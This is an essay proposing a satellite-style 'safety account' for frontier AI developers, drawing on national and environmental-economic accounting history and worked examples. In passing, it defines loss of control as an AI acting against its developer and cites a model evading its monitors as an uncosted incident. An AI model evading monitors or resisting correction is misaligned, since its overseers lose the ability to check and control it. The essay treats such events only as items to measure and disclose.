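# A satellite account for frontier AI safety: what environmental-economic accounting suggests and how AI developers' disclosures differ

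## National accounts, company accounts and satellite accounts

A satellite account is a set of statistical tables that supplements a country's main economic accounts. It uses the same definitions, so readers can compare figures between the two, but it does not change the main totals. Countries keep satellite accounts for tourism, health care, unpaid housework and other subjects that the main accounts leave out or do not show separately. The United Nations publishes a full standard for the environment, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA), which covers subjects such as forests, water, pollution and spending on environmental protection.

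A "safety account" here applies the same arrangement to a single AI developer. It is a set of regular safety tables that accompany the developer's financial statements and use the same definitions. The idea is hypothetical, and whether it could work depends a good deal on how national and company accounts work.

### What national accounts measure

National accounts are roughly a country's version of a company's books. They record what the country produces, who earns the income from it, how households and governments spend or save that income, and what everybody owns and owes at the end of the period. Most countries follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), a set of definitions and rules. The current edition dates from June 2025, when the UN Economic and Social Council passed a short resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote. The rules have no legal force. The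 United Nations offers them as guidance and hopes that as many countries as possible will follow them, so that their figures are comparable.

A government office usually compiles the national accounts. According to the IMF, the national statistics agency usually produces gross domestic product (GDP) and related figures, while the central bank often handles the financial statistics.

GDP measures production. If a software firm sells $100 million of subscriptions in a year and pays other firms $60 million for computing, electricity and legal advice, its value added is $40 million. The other $60 million is the output of its suppliers, who subtract their own purchases in turn, so nothing is counted twice. GDP is the total value added of all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies on them. Statisticians can also calculate it by adding up final spending or incomes. The three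 methods should in theory give the same result, but in practice the results differ because the data come from such a wide range of sources, according to the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2008*.

Any account also needs a reporting boundary, a rule for what it includes. The SNA counts the vegetables a family grows for itself but not the meals it cooks. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, the introduction to the 2025 edition, defends this as a deliberate compromise. It argues that including values for home cooking and childcare would obscure the figures people use to study markets. Including them would also make everyone who cooks dinner count as self-employed, so unemployment would become almost impossible by definition. Some harms fall outside the boundary too. An older version of the chapter gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air around it. The accounts show no loss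 unless somebody makes the factory pay.

Inside the boundary there are stocks and flows. A stock is an amount at a date, such as the value of the machines that a country's firms own on 31 December. A flow is an amount that comes in or goes out during a period, such as the machines they buy between January and December. An accounting identity, meaning an equation that must hold by definition, ties the two together:

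closing stock = opening stock + additions − reductions

The SNA explains the whole difference between one balance sheet and the next, using separate accounts for purchases and wear, for losses such as disasters, and for price changes. Suppose firms start the year with machines worth $500 million. They buy $80 million more, lose $50 million to wear and $10 million to a flood, and rising prices add $20 million to the value of the rest. Their machines must then be worth $540 million at the end of the year. If the closing balance sheet shows $560 million, the compiler knows that a flow is missing or one of the other figures is wrong.

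### What a company's accounts contain

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) lists four main financial statements, two of which matter most here.

The income statement records flows over a period, usually a year or a quarter. The company starts with sales, then subtracts the direct cost of what it sold, then its other operating expenses (administrative salaries, marketing, research on new products), then interest and tax. The remainder is its profit or loss.

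The balance sheet is a table of stocks at the end of the period. It obeys an identity of its own:

assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity

If a company has $10 billion of cash, buildings and computers and $4 billion of liabilities, its equity, the part that belongs to its owners, is $6 billion. Besides bank loans, the SEC's examples of liabilities include payroll, taxes, services the company still owes to customers, and the cost of cleaning up environmental damage.

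Notes after the statements explain which accounting methods the company chose, including those that depend on management's hardest judgements, and give detail on matters such as tax, pensions and share options. American listed companies follow a national set of rules, generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Companies in more than 140 jurisdictions follow the International Financial Reporting Standards instead.

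Management prepares all of this, including the notes, and an outside auditor examines it. Under *AS 1000*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the audits of public companies, management is responsible for the statements and the auditor for expressing an opinion on them. The auditor must gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Information is material, roughly, if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. An auditor who finds nothing seriously wrong declares, in the wording of the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, that the statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", which falls well short of guaranteeing that every figure is right.

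### Many respondents or one

Most of the differences between national accounts and company accounts result from their sources of information. A statistical office compiles national accounts from information about others, such as business and household surveys, customs records and tax returns, whereas a company prepares its statements from its own records.

A statistical office cannot produce national accounts just by adding up company accounts. Suppose a firm paid $10 million for a building that will last 20 years, and an equivalent building would now cost $16 million. Business accounts commonly use the original price, so the firm charges $500,000 a year for wear. A national accountant charges $800,000, because the SNA values what producers use up at current prices. There are thousands of firms and many such conventions, which is why the United Nations calls firm-by-firm correction impractical.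 Offices instead total the data first, at least in part, and adjust afterwards.

The office can also check its figures in a way that a single company cannot. When a firm buys $5 million of computing time, it records the purchase and the payment in its own books, and the seller makes two more entries in its books. National accountants record all four entries and require the total supply of each product to equal its total use. If buyers' purchases of computing exceed what sellers and importers supplied, some of the figures are wrong, and the compiler can look for the error. A company's books contain only its own side of each transaction, although auditors can ask its customers and suppliers for confirmation.

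Still, national and company accounts are more alike than their difference in scale suggests. The SNA took its bookkeeping rules from business, and the United Nations accepts that statisticians could, in principle, draw up the SNA's main accounts and balance sheets for a single unit, such as a company. The accounting logic is therefore no barrier to moving from country to company. Any difficulties lie in who supplies the figures and who can contradict them.

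### What makes a table a satellite account

Chapter 29 of the 2008 SNA describes satellite accounts as linked to the central system but distinct from it, and divides them into two types. The OECD's *Developing thematic satellite accounts* uses the same division.

The first type rearranges the categories of the core accounts, or adds detail to them, but leaves the underlying concepts essentially unchanged. Tourism is the usual example. The standard list of industries includes airlines, hotels and restaurants, which serve both visitors and locals, but not tourism. A tourism account adds up the visitors' share of each industry's sales. GDP does not change, because it already included those sales.

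The second type changes the standard concepts. An account of unpaid housework, for example, widens the production boundary so that cooking and childcare count as output. Nobody pays for them, so the compiler has to estimate their value, perhaps from the price of similar services or the cost of providing them. Accounts of this type can also use physical units such as hours or tonnes. The United Nations' *Chapter 38. Thematic Accounts* sets limits on these changes. If home cooking counts as production, the same value must also appear as income and as consumption, because production must equal income and supply must equal use. The compiler should also label the wider concepts so that nobody mistakes them for the standard ones.

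The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the previous edition but drops the word "satellite". According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Chapter 23 Thematic accounts*, accounts that rearrange the standard accounts are now called "thematic", and those that widen their boundaries are called "extended". In the SEEA, tables of spending on environmental protection are thematic and tables of impacts on the environment are extended. The older term is still used and covers both kinds, which is convenient here because an account of frontier AI safety needs both.

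According to Eurostat's *Building the System of National Accounts*, statisticians keep such tables outside the core so that the accounts can address more questions without making the central figures less comparable. Statisticians can also use satellite accounts to experiment. Input-output analysis, which traces how industries buy from one another, began outside the core and later became part of the SNA.

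People use the word "account" loosely for almost any collection of indicators, and three near relatives are easy to confuse with a satellite account. A composite index boils many measures down to one score. Somebody has to choose the weights, and if a critic prefers other weights, no arithmetic will settle the matter. A dashboard sets several measures side by side, each with its own coverage and dates, and nothing obliges them to add up. In an account, by contrast, an outsider can catch certain errors with a pencil: if this year's opening stock differs from last year's closing stock, something has gone wrong or someone owes an explanation. (That is no guarantee of truth. A set of invented numbers can balance perfectly well.)

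A footnote to a company's accounts is closer to a satellite account, because it follows the same rules as the statements and often has its own tables. But it is part of the financial statements: its purpose is to explain their figures, and the auditor's opinion covers it. A satellite account is separate from the main accounts and can include quantities that don't belong on a balance sheet.

### What a safety account would cover

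A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. "Safety" can mean a great many things in connection with such a company. Here it covers four kinds of harm:

- misuse, where a person uses a model to do serious damage, for instance to attack a computer network or to make a weapon;
- loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably correct or stop it;
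- serious accidents, where a system causes grave harm that nobody intended;
- security failures, such as the theft of a model or a break-in to the systems that hold it.

The account excludes copyright, bias and the effect of AI on jobs because covering them as well would require different units and probably different compilers.

An AI safety account would draw on both types of satellite account. The salaries of safety researchers are already in the income statement, under research or some other heading, so a table of safety spending would only have to pull them out and regroup them, much as a tourism account does with hotel bills. But financial statements have no line for incidents, or for safety problems that the company has found and not yet fixed, unless these cost or threaten to cost the company money. To count them, the account would have to set a new boundary and a new unit.

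The question then has two parts. The first is whether a design made for countries, where an office compiles figures about thousands of units, can work for one company that reports on itself. The second is whether using it for a company would avoid the SEEA's trouble with data access. Statistical offices depend on what respondents give them, and they may have to withhold a figure that would expose one firm's data. A company already has its own data, but if it compiles its own safety account, it is both respondent and compiler, which makes the account less independent. The answer to the second part therefore depends on whether anyone can make up for that loss of independence.

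### Earlier proposals

The fullest comparison between AI disclosure and accounting comes from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, an August 2025 reissue of an essay about a year older. O'Reilly starts with the American stock market crash of 1929. Afterwards a private body, the American Institute of Accountants, proposed "generally accepted accounting principles", which standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries for their own use. Congress then passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies with publicly traded securities to report regularly in a standard format, and it left the details to the accountants. A non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has set those details since 1973.

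O'Reilly wants AI standards to develop in a similar way. Developers would share the measures and controls they already use to run their systems, and an industry body would turn the best of these into what he calls "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". Auditors with privileged access would check the results. Developers would publish some figures and share others only with the auditors.

The history also gives a reason to doubt the proposal. Accountants in the 1930s had centuries of practice to codify, nearly all of it measured in money, while AI developers have a few years of practice and no common unit. The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs, concedes something similar in its foreword to the reissue. It says that finding a standard language for so young a technology was a struggle and that "we didn't get very far initially". The project turned instead to telemetry,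 the logs and monitoring data that companies collect as their systems run, and to the technical protocols that let AI systems communicate. Telemetry helps the case for a safety account. If companies already monitor their systems through internal dashboards, part of the raw material exists, and the obstacle is more the lack of agreed definitions and of any duty to publish than a lack of data.

O'Reilly borrows accounting's institutions, such as registration, standard-setters and auditors, but not its arithmetic. His essay has no tables with opening and closing stocks, no identity that the figures must satisfy, and no link between a safety measure and a line in the financial statements.

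Christoph's World Economic Forum essay, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, borrows from environmental policy. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Developers whose safeguards did well in independent evaluations would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. The scheme is attractive because cloud companies already meter and bill computing power. Christoph acknowledges the weakness that "Compute is not harm" and would add incident reporting and other rules. The permits would put a price on an input, but they would not record what a developer spent on safety, what went wrong, or which problems were still open at the end of the year. A register of permits would therefore supply at most one row of a safety account.

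Official statisticians defined AI in the 2025 SNA so that countries can make it visible in their accounts, according to an article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Their aim is to measure the digital economy, not the safety of what it produces. None of these proposals is a worked-out safety account modelled on the SEEA. No such account has come to light elsewhere, although nobody appears to have searched exhaustively.

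## How environmental accounts came to be kept outside the core

When loggers clear a forest and sell the timber, GDP rises by the value they add, and nobody subtracts anything for the lost trees. In the 1980s the World Bank and the UN Environment Programme held joint workshops, partly to look for measures of national income adjusted for such losses. The environment ended up in separate accounts instead, largely because the experts could not agree how to make the adjustment.

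### A deduction from net output

Bartelmus, Stahmer and van Tongeren (1991), in *Integrated Environmental and Economic Accounting*, objected that the national accounts ignored the growing scarcity of natural resources and the damage from pollution. Their remedy started from net value added, which is value added minus the wear on machines and buildings. From this they deducted "imputed environmental costs", meaning estimates of the harm to nature that nobody pays for. These costs could arise from production, from household consumption or from the use of man-made assets. For a whole country the sum is:

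environmentally adjusted net domestic product = GDP − wear on fixed capital − imputed environmental costs

If GDP is $1,000 billion, wear is $150 billion and environmental costs are $40 billion, the ordinary net figure is $850 billion and the adjusted figure is $810 billion.

The three men kept to the SNA's concepts as far as they could and designed the framework as a satellite system. It became the basis for the United Nations' *Integrated Environmental and Economic Accounting* (1993), an interim handbook and the first version of the SEEA. The SNA was then under revision, so statisticians had a chance to put the environment into the core. According to the handbook's preface, they could not reach an international consensus on so fundamental a change because they knew too little and their views differed too much. The UN Statistical Commission, where national statisticians settle such standards,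 endorsed the satellite approach. Governments at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development did too, recommending environmental accounts as a complement to the traditional ones "for the foreseeable future". The 1993 SNA gained a section on environmental satellite accounts and some refinements to its treatment of natural assets.

The United Nations handbook offered several versions of the SEEA, which shows how unsettled the subject was. The most limited version only regrouped existing SNA figures, while another went further and added quantities in physical units. For readers who wanted to deduct environmental costs in full, the handbook gave three ways to put a price on them.

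Suppose a factory's waste ruins a lake, and accountants want to deduct the damage from GDP. An accountant who uses market values deducts $2 million, the fall in the market value of the lake's fishery. One who uses the cost of prevention deducts $5 million, the amount it would have cost to treat the waste beforehand. One who uses a survey (a method known as contingent valuation) deducts $12 million, the total that people nearby say they would pay for a clean lake. All three methods are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a single GDP figure can include only one of these deductions.

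### From handbook to standard

In 2003 the United Nations revised the SEEA jointly with the European Commission, the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank. The new version drew on a decade of practice in many countries, but it was still a handbook, and it set out the alternatives where the experts disagreed.

The Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting submitted the United Nations' *SEEA Central Framework* (2012) to the Statistical Commission, which adopted it that year as an international statistical standard. The drafters reached agreement partly by narrowing its scope. They kept a deduction for depletion, the using up of resources such as oil, or timber cut faster than it regrows, but left out money values for degradation, the loss of quality in air, water and ecosystems.

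Ecosystems got their own volume, SEEA Ecosystem Accounting, in 2021. The United Nations' *System of environmental-economic accounting* describes it as a way to measure the extent and condition of ecosystems and the services they provide, and to value those services. The Statistical Commission adopted the chapters on physical measurement as a standard. Thirty years after the first framework, however, governments were still wary of pricing ecosystems, and the Commission gave the chapters on monetary values a lower status, as recognised principles and recommendations.

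### The American accounts of 1994

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles American GDP, began work on environmental accounts in 1992. President Clinton sped up the project. In a 1993 Earth Day speech, which the National Research Council's *Nature's Numbers* (1999) quotes, he promised "Green GDP measures" that would include changes in the natural environment in the calculation of national income.

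BEA's plan was more modest than the speech. All the environmental estimates would go into satellite accounts, and BEA had no plan to redefine GDP. The first phase, which BEA published in the spring of 1994, covered oil, gas and other minerals. Timber, fish and water would come next, then clean air and places for recreation.

Congress stopped the work anyway. In its report on the Commerce Department's 1995 budget, a House committee conceded that the measurements might have value but doubted that the department had dealt with questions of method and use. It told the department to suspend the project, which it called "Green GDP", until an independent body had reviewed it. According to *Greening the GDP*, an article in the magazine Resources, the motives behind the order have "never been made entirely clear".

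A panel chaired by the economist William Nordhaus conducted the review for the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies. In 1999 the panel judged BEA's methods sound and its first results useful, and urged Congress to authorise and fund the work again. The council reported that minerals made up a fairly small part of American wealth and that the real value of proven reserves had stayed roughly constant, neither of which anyone had properly established before.

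The panel's main complaint was that BEA had been too timid, even though a sceptical Congress had ordered the review. BEA had started with minerals because the data were good, but the panel expected air quality to matter far more. It estimated that a small programme would cost about $1.5 million a year, and a full set of accounts about $10 million a year for a decade or longer. BEA did not resume the programme on anything like that scale.

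### The case for keeping them separate

The National Academies panel was enthusiastic about environmental accounting but did not want the environment included in GDP. The last chapter of its book, *Overall Appraisal of Environmental Accounting in the United States*, recommends that the core accounts continue to cover mainly market activity. This recommendation rests on three premises, some stronger than others.

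One reason to keep environmental accounts outside the core is that the core figures must stay comparable over time. GDP moves closely with unemployment, tax revenue and the budget deficit, so forecasters need a long series on a constant definition. If statisticians started to deduct pollution damage this year, growth might appear to collapse even though only the definition had changed. They could recalculate earlier years, as they do after each revision of the SNA, but that requires historical data, and much of the environment had no usable data. BEA had looked at soil, wild fish, air and water, among other things, and found either doubtful figures or no suitable ones. Comparability is therefore a good reason to exclude items that lack usable historical data, but a weaker reason to exclude the environment as a whole.

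Another premise is that disputed values should be kept out of figures that people trust. Even minerals, which have market prices, were hard to value. BEA could not tell whether proved American reserves gained or lost value in 1987. Its estimates ranged from a loss of $0.1 billion to a gain of $3 billion, small amounts beside that year's $298 billion of net investment in buildings, equipment and inventories. Clean air has no market price at all. Contingent valuation can supply one by asking people what they would pay, but the National Academies point out that a person who offers money to save spotted owls, and then more to clean up Prince William Sound, never has to fit both offers into one budget. Recording such values in a satellite account keeps their errors out of GDP and every ratio that uses it, such as public debt as a share of output.

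Leaving a cost out of GDP counts it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. The panel accepted that the traditional accounts mislead in this way, but still thought a comparable market measure was essential. It wanted other measures alongside it so that users could choose how to combine them.

The remaining premise is that a new method needs room for trial and error. BEA treated the discovery of an oil field as investment and the SEEA did not, and the panel thought BEA's treatment was economically sounder. BEA did worse on pollution. It deducted nothing for degradation, apparently because it assumed that spending on pollution control exactly offset the damage, which the panel said never happens. Satellite accounts let both offices publish their treatments, compare them and correct them. In the core accounts, someone would have had to choose a treatment before anyone knew which was better,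 and every later correction would have disrupted the main series.

These arguments carry over fairly well to an AI developer. Investors need to compare its profit from year to year. There is no agreed dollar value for an episode in which a model evaded its monitors and did no harm, and putting an invented one into the income statement would make profit less informative. The argument for leaving room to experiment is the weakest for a company, because a developer that is free to try new definitions is also free to drop one when the result looks bad, and it has more to gain from doing so than a statistical office does.

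### Figures that are easy to ignore

The objection to keeping environmental accounts outside the core is that politicians and journalists watch GDP. A separate table doesn't change the headlines, and few people notice if it disappears. The American record offers considerable support for this objection.

After *Nature's Numbers*, the next big federal attempt came in January 2023, when the Biden White House released its *National Strategy to Develop Statistics for Environmental-Economic Decisions* (2023). Twenty-seven agencies helped produce the strategy, a 15-year plan to build accounts for land, water, minerals and other natural assets, first as experiments and eventually as official statistics. It met resistance in Congress. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker complained that none of the three offices responsible for the strategy had been willing to appear and defend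 it. Work continued, and by April 2024 agencies had produced pilot accounts from existing data, according to the White House's *A Successful Inaugural Year for Natural Capital Accounting in the United States* (2024). In its *BEA 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024), the Bureau of Economic Analysis requested $6.276 million and ten posts for the 2025 budget year to develop environmental-economic accounts.

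A year later, under President Trump, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) no longer included the request. It proposed no new programmes and a cut of 80 posts in the economic accounts. BEA would concentrate on statistics that the law requires and move resources "away from supplementary estimates".

No formal withdrawal of the 2023 strategy has come to light, but neither has any sign that federal agencies are still carrying it out. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Why nature belongs on America's balance sheet*, an interview with Ken Bagstad, who led the federal work, refers to it as a "Biden-era effort" and to Bagstad as a former government economist. Bagstad reports that researchers and state governments in Wyoming and Hawaii are now building accounts of their own. (The National Nature Assessment, which stopped in January 2025 after Trump revoked the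 order behind it, was a separate scientific report, as CPR News' *Trump dismantled a first-of-its-kind nature report* (2025) makes clear.)

*Discontinued or Delayed Statistics*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), lists two other supplementary accounts that the agency dropped: its digital economy account in July 2024 and its statistics on economic well-being in March 2025. Yet the same list includes dozens of detailed tables from the main national accounts, so being in the core did not protect them. BEA kept GDP, consumer spending and the trade balance, and its stated reason was that the law requires them. If a legal requirement is what protects a statistic, a legislature could protect a separate account by making it compulsory. For an AI developer's safety tables, such a requirement matters more than where the tables appear, since a company can stop publishing voluntary tables whenever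 it likes.

It is also doubtful that the environment would have done better inside GDP. Keeping the environmental accounts separate protected the core figures, but Congress still halted the project, and a proposal to change GDP itself would presumably have met more resistance.

### How depletion entered the core

The boundary between core and satellite has since moved in one place, the treatment of depletion. The 2008 SNA recorded depletion under "other changes in the volume of assets", alongside losses from disasters, so it did not affect income. The 2025 SNA treats it as a cost of production, much like wear on machinery, as Singh (2025) explains in a comparison of the two editions.

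Take a mining company that sells $100 million of ore and spends $30 million on fuel and other supplies. Its machinery loses $10 million of value through wear, and its deposit loses $15 million because there is less ore in the ground. Gross value added is $70 million under both editions. Net value added was $60 million under the old rules and is $45 million under the new ones. For a whole country:

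net domestic product = GDP − wear on fixed capital − depletion of natural resources

The argument for the change is old. In a guidance note for the revision, de Haan, Ribarsky and colleagues quote the 2008 SNA's view that value added is in theory a net concept, because wear reduces the value of existing assets and creates nothing new. The same reasoning applies to the depletion of ore. According to the United Nations' *Consolidated List of Recommendations*, the accounts allocate part of the depletion to the government when it collects rent from the mining company.

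The new rule leaves GDP unchanged, so it will have little effect on public debate if everyone keeps quoting GDP. The revisers evidently saw this. OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts* expects statistical offices to publish growth in net domestic product as well as in GDP. The Capitals Coalition, which campaigns for this kind of accounting, predicts in *A new lens of prosperity* that the net figure will make the loss of resources visible to decision-makers, but that remains to be seen. The first numbers may also be rough. Experimental estimates in the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) use the entire net operating surplus of the extractive industries, roughly their profit before interest and tax, as a stand-in for depletion.

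Depletion could move into the core accounts because the old objections to it had weakened. Ore and oil have market prices, statisticians had been deducting depletion in satellite accounts since 1993, and deducting it from the net figure leaves the GDP series intact. Clean air and pollination do not meet the same conditions. In a draft of the new edition, the United Nations acknowledged that rainfall and pollination may be vital to a country's farming but kept them outside the core because they are not processes of production. The satellite account therefore served as a testing ground, as its defenders had said it would, but moving one item into the core took more than thirty years.

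The Central Framework now needs revising to match the updated core. The Statistical Commission approved a revision in March 2024 and a list of 29 issues in 2025, and the United Nations (2026) expects to finish in 2028. One draft paper, *Consistency with the 2025 SNA update issues* (United Nations, 2026), covers depletion and who counts as the economic owner of a natural resource. The proposals are going out for comment in three rounds. Nine papers went out between February and April 2026, and comments on the next ten were due by 7 August, according to the United Nations' *Global consultations* (2026). At the start of September, the United Nations still listed the third round as "coming soon". The committee in charge will draft its recommendations only after that round closes.

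## What the SEEA tables contain and how they balance

The SEEA has four main kinds of table. Physical flow accounts track materials and energy through the economy, and asset accounts record stocks of resources such as timber and ore. Activity accounts identify spending that benefits the environment, and ecosystem accounts record the size and condition of ecosystems such as forests and wetlands. No country has to compile them all. The United Nations expects each statistical office to begin with the tables that suit its policies, data and resources. According to Eurostat's *Greenhouse gas emission accounts* (2026), EU law already required six sets of tables, including air emissions and energy, when a 2024 amendment added forests, environmental subsidies and ecosystems.

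### Physical flows

In a hypothetical country with a single natural forest, statisticians measure wood in units of 1,000 cubic metres. In one year, loggers cut down 75 units. They leave 3 units of branches and broken wood on the ground and sell the other 72 as logs. Traders import 8 more units of logs.

A physical flow account sorts these quantities into three groups. Natural inputs are what the economy takes from the environment, here the 75 units of felled timber. Products are the goods businesses make and trade, such as the logs. Residuals are what businesses and households discard or emit, such as the branches, unwanted sawdust, smoke and waste water.

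As in the core accounts, the total supply of each product must equal its total use. The UN Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting's *SEEA Central Framework Chapter 2 Accounting structure* (2012) sets out the equation, which in plain terms is:

output + imports = use by industries + use by households + additions to inventories and fixed assets + exports

The supply of logs is 72 + 8 = 80 units. If sawmills use 55, exporters ship 20 and households use none, the remaining 5 must have gone into inventories.

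Another identity is that any material entering the economy, or any business or household within it, must go back to the environment, stay in stock, or end up in a product. The sawmills' 55 units must turn up as planks, offcuts and sawdust (ignoring the little that wood shrinks as it dries). This identity is unusually strong because mass and energy do not disappear, so if 4 units are missing, there is a measurement error.

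Compilers still have to decide where the economy ends and the environment begins. Rubbish in a controlled landfill counts as waste accumulated within the economy, while smoke from a chimney counts as a flow to the environment. A family that gathers its own firewood is both a producer and a consumer, because the SEEA treats everything people consume as having first been produced. Each physical table uses a single unit, such as tonnes, cubic metres or joules, so that its entries can be added together.

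### Assets

An asset account explains how a stock changed between two dates. Suppose the forest held 1,000 units of timber at the start of the year. It grew by 60, loggers felled 75 and a storm destroyed 5:

1,000 + 60 − 75 − 5 = 980

The same account in money needs one more row, for changes in price. If standing timber was worth $50,000 a unit in January and $55,000 in December, and the compiler values the year's growth and losses at the January price for simplicity, the two versions look like this:

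| | Timber (units) | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 50.00 |
| Growth | +60 | +3.00 |
| Felled | −75 | −3.75 |
| Lost in the storm | −5 | −0.25 |
| Change in price | – | +4.90 |
| Closing stock | 980 | 53.90 |

The forest shrank by 2% while its value rose by nearly 8%. Someone who saw only the first and last lines of the money column would think the forest was doing well.

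The standard form also has rows for reappraisals and reclassifications. Suppose foresters survey the woods with better instruments and find 30 units that earlier surveys missed. The forest has not grown, so the compiler enters the 30 units as an "upwards reappraisal". If the government turns part of the forest into a park and the statisticians move its trees to another category, that is a reclassification. Without these rows, the better survey would look like growth and the change of category like a loss. A safety account would have the same problem, because a developer that tests its models more thoroughly will find more faults in them.

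Asset and flow accounts share some entries. The 75 units of felled timber count as a reduction in the asset account and as a natural input in the flow account, and the two numbers must match. The storm damage appears only in the asset account, because no business used the wood.

### Spending chosen by purpose

Like a tourism account, activity accounts, which the 2012 framework calls functional accounts, regroup money that is mostly already in the core accounts. The compiler first has to decide which activities count as environmental.

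An activity counts if its primary purpose is to reduce or eliminate pressures on the environment, or to use natural resources more efficiently. Installing a filter on a factory chimney clearly counts. Switching to a delivery route because it is cheaper probably does not, even if it also saves diesel and reduces air pollution.

Companies do much of this work for themselves and never sell it. A factory, for example, may burn its waste to generate its own electricity. The core accounts mostly leave out such internal activity, but the SEEA is designed to identify it and value it at cost, meaning wages, materials and wear on equipment, with no profit added. Most safety work at an AI developer is also internal, so this rule is a useful precedent.

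The weakness of classifying spending by purpose is that nobody can observe a purpose directly. A new boiler may cut both fuel bills and emissions, and the company that bought it may not know which reason mattered more. The 2012 framework does not deal explicitly with secondary environmental purposes (de la Fuente, 2025, *Guidance note C4 secondary purposes*). The United Nations is considering the question in the current revision. A single Classification of Environmental Purposes, adopted in 2024, will also replace the separate lists of eligible purposes for environmental protection and resource management (UN, 2026, *Guidance Note discussion*).

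Arithmetic checks are less useful for the spending table than for the timber accounts. They can show that the table agrees with the total in the core accounts, but the table will still balance if a company records an ordinary boiler as environmental protection.

### Extent and condition

Ecosystem accounts record extent and condition separately because a forest can lose its birds without losing any area. An extent account works like the timber account, but in hectares. If a forest covers 10,000 hectares at the start of the year and farmers clear 200, the account shows 9,800 at the end.

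A condition account scores the state of the ecosystem against a fixed reference level. Suppose ecologists choose as their reference a similar forest that people have barely disturbed, where 40 species of bird breed. If they count 30 species in January and 28 in December, then:

- opening score = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75
- closing score = 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70

The scores are comparable over time only if the reference stays the same. If the ecologists switched in December to a poorer forest with 35 species, the closing score would be 0.80, and the forest would seem to have improved in a year when it lost two species. Ecologists can reasonably disagree about which reference to choose, but changing it without recalculating the earlier scores makes the account useless for tracking change.

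Condition scores also lack the internal check that a timber account has. The change from 0.75 to 0.70 is calculated by subtraction, and no other entries in the table have to add up to −0.05, so an error in the December count would not be detectable from the table.

### What ties the tables to the core

Four shared rules do most to link these tables to the national accounts. They concern industry, period, valuation and residence.

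The industries are the same. If the core accounts treat a paper company as part of manufacturing, its emissions go under manufacturing as well.

The period is normally the same year. Environmental data don't always fit that period. Hydrologists, for example, often measure water over 12 months that begin and end when storage is low, so the compiler has to adjust their figures. *Measuring Planet A* (Obst 2019), a paper for a meeting of environmental accountants, asks compilers to make such adjustments explicit or, if they leave the data unadjusted, to state what they assumed. Money entries follow the accrual principle, as company accounts do, so if a sawmill buys logs in December and pays in January, the purchase is recorded in December.

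The monetary columns use market prices, meaning what a willing buyer pays a willing seller. The framework excludes wider social values by design, such as what a forest is worth to people who walk in it. The columns are therefore narrower than many environmentalists would like, but readers can safely compare them with GDP.

### Residence and the Danish ships

The national accounts cover the businesses and people resident in a country, wherever they operate. Statistics Denmark's *Energy and air emission accounts* counts a company as resident if it is economically active in Denmark for more than a year, including branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms. Ships and aircraft count towards the country of the company that operates them.

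Greenhouse gas inventories, which governments use for their climate targets, instead assign emissions to the country where they occur. They assign emissions from international shipping and aviation to the country where the operator bought the fuel, but list them separately from the national total.

The choice makes little difference for most countries, but Denmark has a very large shipping company whose ships take on most of their fuel and emit most of their fumes abroad. As a result, carbon dioxide emissions in the Danish accounts are more than twice those in the Danish inventory, according to Eurostat.

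Neither total is wrong, and a bridge table connects them. Statistics Denmark starts from the emissions of Danish economic activities, subtracts those of Danish ships, planes and vehicles abroad, and then adjusts for other differences in transport and cross-border trade. With invented figures in millions of tonnes:

80 − 44 (ships) − 2 (planes) − 1 (vehicles) − 1 (other differences) = 32

Environmental accountants use residence because GDP is measured that way. Danish GDP includes what the shipping company earns around the world. If the accounts left out its ships' emissions, Danish shipping would appear to earn a lot while emitting very little.

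A company similarly has to choose whether its safety figures cover the whole corporate group, one model, or only the products it sells to the public. Any of these might suit some purpose, but only figures for the whole group have the same scope as the revenue and costs in its financial statements.

### Wood and money side by side

Once the definitions match, a compiler can put physical and monetary figures in one table, which the SEEA calls a combined presentation. There is no standard layout, and the table can be short. For the invented forest, with value added for the logging industry, it might look like this:

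| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth (units) | 60 | 60 |
| Felled (units) | 60 | 75 |
| Lost in storms (units) | 0 | 5 |
| Closing stock (units) | 1,000 | 980 |
| Value added ($ million) | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Depletion ($ million) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Value added minus depletion ($ million) | 4.50 | 4.25 |

The national accounts alone would show an industry that grew by 11%. The wood figures explain how: loggers cut 25% more timber and earned less from each unit, about $67,000 instead of $75,000. They also cut 15 units more than grew back. At $50,000 a unit, that depletion comes to $0.75 million, and after deducting it the industry did worse than the year before. (The storm damage is a real loss, but the loggers didn't cause it, so it is not part of their costs.)

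Eurostat uses a combined presentation of this kind to set the EU's greenhouse gas emissions beside its gross value added. Between 2013 and 2024, emissions fell by 20% and value added rose by 20%, so emissions per euro of value added fell by about a third. In transport and storage, the main exception, emissions rose by 14% and emissions per euro barely changed.

Ratios of this kind can mislead. Irish manufacturing's emissions per euro of value added fell by 67% over the same period, but its total emissions rose by 10% because value added more than tripled. Eurostat suggests that multinationals changing their domiciles and tax practices might explain the increase in value added. A fast-growing AI developer could similarly report fewer incidents per dollar of revenue without having become any safer. Publishing both quantities as well as the ratio would address this problem.

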